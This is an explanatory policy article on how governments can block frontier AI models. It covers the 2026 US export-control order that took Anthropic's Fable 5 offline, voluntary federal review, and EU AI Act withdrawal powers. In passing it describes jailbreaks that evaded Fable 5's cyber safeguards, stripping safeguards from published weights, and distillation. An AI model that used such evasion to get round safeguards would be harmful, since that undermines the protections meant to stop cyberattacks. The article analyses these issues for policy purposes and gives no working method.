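# Government power to block frontier AI models: proportionality, procedural safeguards and public participation

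## What it means for a government to block an AI model

A government blocks an AI model when it takes a binding measure that stops, delays, restricts or withdraws the model. Such measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the larger members of Anthropic's Claude family and OpenAI's GPT series. The power is meant to prevent catastrophes. A model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself, or that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, might contribute to deaths and irreversible damage, so there is an obvious case for stopping it before it reaches the public. But the power to block models also gives officials power over the companies that make them, the businesses that depend on them and, since people use models to write and to inform themselves, speech. Officials can get the facts wrong, or knowingly misuse the power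 to punish a company that has annoyed them.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) grants that the catastrophic impacts of frontier models remain theoretical but maintains that their capabilities, especially in cyber operations, are already real. The power to block these models also exists. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide. As Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) put it five days later, the United States could now stop a frontier model and was willing to, but it had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public could know that it was sound.

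### Which models, and at what stage

Lawmakers need a test that they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and most use the amount of computing that goes into training. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state, international and industry frameworks, found that American bills often combine a high training threshold with thresholds for computing cost or revenue. The European Union sets a lower training threshold and can also designate models below it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

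Computing power is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and thresholds based on it go out of date. Anthropic expects that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case the law may need a threshold based on capability. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 already uses capability. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber skills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. These tests measure danger more directly than computing power does, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold is. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) noted that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model".

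Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer. Companies also use their own models in-house, for instance to write code or help build the next model. This is called internal deployment, and a block on release does not restrict it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that unreleased models could still leak to adversaries or be misused inside the company. She preferred regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of each company's most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed that developers assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release. He made the proposal in an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

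Other proposals would have the government intervene at different stages. A commentary in Just Security defends a power to pause a model only when its developer wants to release it broadly, because this keeps regulators out of training, testing and refinement. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause all development of advanced AI until a new regulator has rules and review processes in place.

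The word "safeguard" has two senses in this debate. A model safeguard is a technical or access measure that limits what users can get a model to do, such as refusing certain requests, passing them to a weaker model, or admitting only customers whose identity the developer has checked. A jailbreak is a way around such a measure. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market, it had new guardrails that limited its capabilities, and it fell back on inferior models more often. A procedural safeguard limits what officials can do, through requirements such as notice, written reasons, a hearing, an expiry date and court review.

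Safeguards also affect whether blocking a model makes sense. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency would assess the risk a model poses as deployed, taking its safeguards into account. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how strong its safeguards are.

### From conditions to a ban

The mildest measure is a condition, which lets the developer release the model only after taking a required step, such as strengthening a model safeguard or, as Sexton recommends, giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before everyone else. A delay postpones the release. Restricted access makes the model available only to some people or in some places. For example, Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limited release of a new model in June 2026 went only to users in the United States. A suspension takes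 a model that people are already using out of service until further notice, and a withdrawal ends its availability permanently. The most severe measure is a ban, which forbids a whole class of models regardless of the merits of any single one. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that companies that broke the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill could have to surrender their technology to the federal government for destruction.

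Fines don't fit neatly on this scale, because they deter a release without stopping it. Anthropic's framework includes three possible remedies: fines, a prohibition on deploying further covered models until the developer has corrected a violation, and, in extreme cases, a requirement to restrict models already in use. The prohibition is milder than it may sound, because customers keep the models they already have while the developer cannot release new ones.

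A measure can also have a broader effect than its legal label suggests. The June order restricted access by foreign nationals, a moderate measure on paper. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with such a restriction, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Government requests are harder to classify. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model after the administration asked it to, but strictly this was not a block, because a request isn't binding. Whether a company feels free to refuse depends on what it expects to happen if it does. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) calls it "jawboning" when officials obtain a nominally voluntary agreement under the threat of undisclosed sanctions.

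### Why nobody can recall released weights

How much a late block can achieve depends on where the model is stored. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the network turns an input into an output. With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests to those machines and receive only the answers. If the developer stops serving the model, every user loses access. The developer can also tighten a model safeguard or close an abusive account without withdrawing the model.

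Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own hardware, share copies and retrain it until its safeguards no longer work. A government can order the developer to close the official download page, but this does not remove existing copies, which may be held in dozens of countries by people no authority can identify. Theft has the same result, which is why Anthropic warns that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it. Outsiders can also partially copy a hosted model by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Switching off a hosted service also does not take back what users have already obtained from it, such as working attack software or a set of instructions.

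Legislators have tried to require AI developers to be able to shut down their models. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a full shutdown requirement that covered copies and plainly modified versions of a model. This was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived a version of it in Congress with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Developers can do this for models they host, but once they publish a model's weights they can't shut down copies beyond their reach, so the only fully effective way to block such a model is to do so before its release.

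### Permission before release, or an order after a finding

A government's power to block an AI model can take two forms. Under prior permission, the developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. Under the second form, the developer may release the model unless officials formally determine that this particular model presents a catastrophic risk and issue an order on that basis. Such an order can still precede the launch if testing reveals the risk early enough. If the authority does nothing, the model stays off the market under prior permission but can be released under the second form.

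Sexton wants prior permission. He argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that somebody should likewise have to answer "Is this model safe to release?" before each launch. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would mostly act on specified violations instead, such as a missing evaluation or a conclusion by an independent evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the risk assessment) that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, provides for emergency orders. Sexton objects that neither the government nor a private auditor ever has to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

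Mandatory testing falls in between. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Even models that passed would be delayed until testing finished. A reporting duty is weaker still. California's current frontier law, S.B. 53, requires companies to report on their mitigations but, as the Just Security commentary points out, not to halt a deployment.

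### Two ways to be wrong

An authority that decides on uncertain evidence will sometimes block a safe model (a false alarm) and sometimes let a dangerous one through (a miss). A false alarm harms users, the developer and firms that have built the model into their work. It can also reduce safety, because a model that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who repair them as to those who exploit them. A miss may allow the catastrophe that the power to block exists to prevent.

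The authority can end a false alarm by lifting the block, although the lost months can't be recovered, whereas the harm from a miss may be permanent. This asymmetry is the main reason for having the power to block, but it does not show how readily officials should use it, since misses might be rare and false alarms frequent. A stricter standard for release produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both, which is why the dispute over testing budgets matters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has $15 million a year, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million.

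Requiring prior permission makes false alarms more likely, because an overworked agency that misses its deadlines in effect blocks every model in its queue. Frontier models appear every few months, and Sexton concedes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years over a decision. Relying on orders after a finding makes misses more likely. Sexton's partial remedy is to make every decision time-limited and as reversible as possible, which reduces the harm from a false alarm while still letting officials act on incomplete evidence.

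Political motives can lead an administration to block a safe model from a developer it dislikes or allow a dangerous one from a developer it favors. Sexton suspects unequal treatment in the Fable 5 case because he believes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received no such order. The source he cites for this compares how well the two models write code, which is weak evidence of how dangerous they are.

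### The main positions

Anthropic wants Congress to create a limited power to block AI models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that government should be able to "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and the longer framework lists optional procedural safeguards. The agency could be required to seek remedies in court instead of imposing them itself, and to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Amodei's November essay repeats the call for a regulator that can ban a release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads the essay's principles as a minimum for legislation. Anthropic is an interested party, and had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days before Amodei's November essay. When Amodei made his first proposal in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted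 fresh accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small developers, which weakens that charge somewhat, but a challenger that grew past them would face the full requirements.

Third Way also wants a statute, but a stricter one that would require vetting by CAISI or by government-licensed private auditors. Sexton argues that this would not give the government a standing veto over releases, because it already has one, with no rules governing its use.

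Opponents of pre-approval agree about the abuse but draw a different lesson from it. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that whoever must approve a release can extract concessions in return. He wrote it for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, a month before the Fable 5 order. His example is China, where a requirement to register algorithms, introduced in 2022, grew into a licensing regime as regulators withheld approval until a model's ideology satisfied them. He would keep CAISI's testing voluntary. The comparison shows how a light requirement can become a strict one, but it applies only in part to the United States because Chinese regulators did not face independent courts.

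Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, expects any "FDA for AI" to lead to regulatory capture and politicised decisions. But he thinks the White House's improvised practice may be worse, because a formal licensing agency would at least have to give public reasons and hear appeals. He asks Congress for a statute that limits the government's power to block models to cases of significant risk. He and Anthropic differ mainly on whether a release should ever have to wait for official approval.

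The Trump administration's stated policy is voluntary review. Its June order invites developers to give the government access to covered models 30 days before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier plan, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Mondaq nonetheless warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official said that it does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August without publishing it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and in mid-October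 Conner still could not establish which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on the subject, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take the most restrictive position. Their bill of September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which their summary defines broadly enough to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks. After a pause on development, other advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass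 in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear on 1 December what form any AI legislation would take. The roundup also describes a more modest demand from outside the AI industry. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that carry catastrophic risk.

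## How the United States has stopped and delayed releases without a dedicated law

Congress has never passed a law on blocking frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped and delayed releases using export-control rules that predate such models, an executive order that invites developers to cooperate, and informal requests that companies had reasons not to refuse. Only the order issued under the export-control rules legally bound a company. It took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June, and officials have since pointed to it when asked what might happen to a developer that does not cooperate.

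### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In the weeks before the launch, testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of dangerous cyber capabilities at once.

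Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported that users could evade the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was, including in Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report on the letter.

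How long Anthropic had to comply is less certain. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) says 90 minutes, but it also dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, two months before it happened. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately, and the sentence Bloomberg quoted from the letter contains no grace period.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking people who logged in to its website would not have been enough, because businesses also build its models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that indirect use by a foreign employee could also count as an export. To be certain of complying, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of its customers' staff. Within hours, it switched off both models for all users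 worldwide but kept its other models online.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On 26 June he partly relented in a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which suggests that officials trusted a short list of known users more than technical filters.

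The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported on. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also stops harmless coding work more often than before.

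Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assign its own staff to work with the testers. It committed to notifying officials quickly when it discovers a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse. It also promised to set aside computing power for government research and to work with its competitors and the government towards a voluntary industry standard.

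Only the classifier addresses the weakness that prompted the order. The other concessions concern later releases and Anthropic's relations with the government, much like those Loesel had warned about a month earlier. The comparison is somewhat weaker because all of the concessions concern security. Anthropic also describes them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so some would probably have happened anyway.

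It is unclear what other developers should learn from the case. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick explained the withdrawal in a post on X, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up with the wrong users. Nothing about the episode ever appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard. Developers that want to avoid the same treatment need those answers.

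### Recklessness or overreaction

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets the administration's account of the export control, given by former White House AI czar David Sacks, beside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both the company and the government had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the danger grave and compared what users could obtain to a cyber weapon. On this account, the government reluctantly used the export control as a last resort against a company that put its consumer product before safety.

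Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A different official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

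Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed nothing that people couldn't get elsewhere. During the shutdown, it tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could match what Fable 5 had produced for the Amazon researchers. It also argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for this reason would stop all new releases. Anthropic further complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models down. It had, however, seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

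Anthropic has so far offered better evidence than the government about how severe the weakness is. It named the models it compared, whereas Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter and officials later described the danger in general terms. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it was losing money by not selling the product it evaluated. It also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding would be awkward for the department, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

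What happened before the letter is also disputed. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention an earlier request to fix or withdraw the model. If officials made one, the company turned down a chance to avoid the order, though it may not have had long. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of its refusal. On his account, there was little time to try a milder measure, which matters for whether the order was proportionate. The four House members asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns, and whether it had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem.

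Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but he said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessments.

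Some suspect that the government issued the June order to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. This evidence is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and an administration intent on punishing the company would have had little reason to settle within three weeks.

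### How a reply to a prompt became an export

The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. These rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Companies need a licence to send many of these items to certain countries or users.

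If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague with a Chinese passport, US regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". This rule lets officials restrict access by foreigners inside the United States, though it doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents. The Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the rule because it worried about the effect on American business, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official speaking on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

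BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The company may apply for a licence, but the letter effectively bans the transactions until BIS grants one. Kessler told the committee that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve these letters.

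Lutnick cited two authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main legal difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive its answers but not the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

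It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot a controlled release. Distillation might turn a foreign laboratory's access into a slow transfer of the technology, which Anthropic has often complained about, but the regulations already deal with a similar case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that giving a foreigner in the United States a program in object code, the form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

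Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, based on the model's answers. If a model gives a foreign user information needed to build attack software that the regulations control, the answer might count as controlled technology, and sending it might count as an export. This theory covers only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as help with a tax return. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick did not rely on individual answers, because his letter controlled the models themselves.

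A control on the weights alone would have been easier to justify. It would not have affected ordinary users and would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, though some of them might have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

The order was also broader than its stated basis. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

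Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the order's legal authority was plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, calls that authority "novel and uncertain". The case for the order looks weaker now that its wording is public, though the statute gives officials considerable discretion. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department withdrew it a week later.

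### A voluntary review with classified tests

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out a much gentler approach. He had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because Sacks objected, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed that even the weaker version was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

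The order gave officials 60 days to develop the classified cyber tests for designating covered frontier models and to design a voluntary framework. Officials share the test results with developers "as appropriate". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will use the model early.

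*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". If a company starts with a few partners and widens access later, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, the government therefore sees the model before any customer does. Officials can influence both when a release happens and who gets the model first.

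Section 3(c) bars officials from using section 3 to create mandatory licensing, but it does not guarantee that developers can release models freely. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give to government departments and denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued to enforce section 3(c).

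The White House still had not released the finished framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right demanded its publication. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large laboratory could plan its next release around rules that a smaller competitor had never seen.

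Secrecy about the benchmarks is easier to justify. Tests of attack skills may reveal how to carry out attacks, and developers could train their models to do well on tests they have seen. Neither reason applies to the procedure, such as how a developer submits a model or what happens after a bad result. Conner left several questions open, including whether a participating company may also share its model with a foreign government. This matters in practice for Anthropic, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

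### Requests and approved lists

On 26 June, the day Lutnick opened Mythos 5 to selected partners, OpenAI announced a restricted release of GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the models could do. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company, reports that the developer called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks.

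Anthropic was under a binding order and OpenAI was not, yet both offered a new model only to a short list of customers known to the government. If they objected, Anthropic or its customers could ask a court to review Lutnick's letter. A developer that restricts a model at the government's request has little to challenge, because on paper the decision was its own.

Mythos 5 shows that informal control can outlast a formal order. After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model abroad, but it did not restore access for all of its Glasswing partners. It said it was still working with the government to expand access to more partners at home and overseas. In mid-July the National Law Review article described the model as limited to approved American institutions. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's sources as saying that Glasswing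 and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, officials could keep a customer from getting Mythos 5 by withholding approval, without having to find that the customer posed a risk.

Government pressure may not be the only reason for the companies' behavior. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 before any official ordered it to, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release, and OpenAI may have had similar worries about GPT-5.6. Companies also gain from good relations with a government that buys their products. But Kessler said in his July testimony that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary process.

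Michael, who handles relations with the laboratories for the White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further in October. The day after the task force's first full meeting, he told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology as precedents. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also criticized AI companies that ask for regulation, suggesting that they want the government to stop them so that rivals do not get ahead.

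Michael's account differs from the rule Lutnick had invoked, section 744.22(b), which requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Whether a company cooperates with the government does not determine whether it creates that risk. To use export controls simply to enforce cooperation, officials would need to find another legal basis or describe a dispute with a company as a security risk. Michael did say that the president would act "should there ever be a real issue", which can be read as a promise to reserve the power for genuine dangers, but the phrase lets the administration decide what counts as one.

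### The White House accord

Alongside this pressure, the administration has sought public commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies and the task force set the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how its controls will keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and an independent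 committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

None of these steps gives the government a new power to block a model. The companies choose their own auditors, and their own boards judge whether they have kept their commitments. The accord could make a later block better informed if auditors find problems and officials hear about them, but the published milestones do not require anyone to report a failed audit to the government.

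Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to Lau and colleagues. The chairs could subpoena the text of the voluntary framework and the risk evaluation that Kessler cited to defend the June letter.

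## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law on blocking frontier models. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had sent out many questions but had not blocked any models.

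The Act is strictest about models with "systemic risk". SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the legal definition, which covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. American bills on catastrophic risk usually require mass casualties or about a billion dollars of damage from one incident. The European definition has no such minimum, so a model that undermined fundamental rights across the continent could qualify even if it caused no deaths.

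### From an alert to a withdrawal

Outside experts can start the process. The Commission has recruited 60 of them for the panel described in *AI Scientific Panel*, and they serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Under *Article 90* in the Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. At least a simple majority of members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons.

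Suspicion is a low standard, but an alert only prompts an inquiry. The Commission may decline to act on an alert and can investigate without one.

The Commission usually begins by requesting information from the developer. Under Article 91, it can ask for documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

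The AI Office can test the model under *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), extend this access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the testers did. Under the voluntary American framework, by contrast, a developer can refuse to give the government access.

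*Article 93* contains the power to block. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the ordinary duties of all general-purpose developers, such as documentation;
- mitigation measures, if testing under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union;
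- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". "Substantiated" presumably means supported by evidence, which has to come from an evaluation rather than from a newspaper or a competitor's tip. But a concern is less than proof, so the Commission would not have to show that harm is likely. If it had received the Amazon report on Fable 5, the report could have justified testing the model, but the Commission could not have demanded stronger safeguards under this provision until the tests supported the concern.

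Read literally, Article 93 applies this condition only to mitigation measures. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for a better filter, but not before it asks the developer to take the whole model off the market. The legislators probably did not intend this. Because EU measures have to be proportionate, European courts would probably demand at least as much evidence for the harsher measure. An advantage of the literal reading is that the Commission could act in an emergency before finishing an evaluation.

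In EU product law, withdrawing a product broadly means stopping further supply, while recalling it also means getting back or disabling what customers already have. A developer can do both with a hosted model by no longer serving it, but it cannot recall published weights.

### Commitments instead of an order

The European Commission says on its AI Act help site that technical compliance dialogues are the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and that the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. These dialogues had been running for a year before the powers took effect.

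The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may open before it requests information, access to a model or a measure under Article 93. A developer cannot insist on one. If the developer of a systemic-risk model uses the dialogue to offer commitments that would mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides then avoid an order that the Commission might have to defend in court. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

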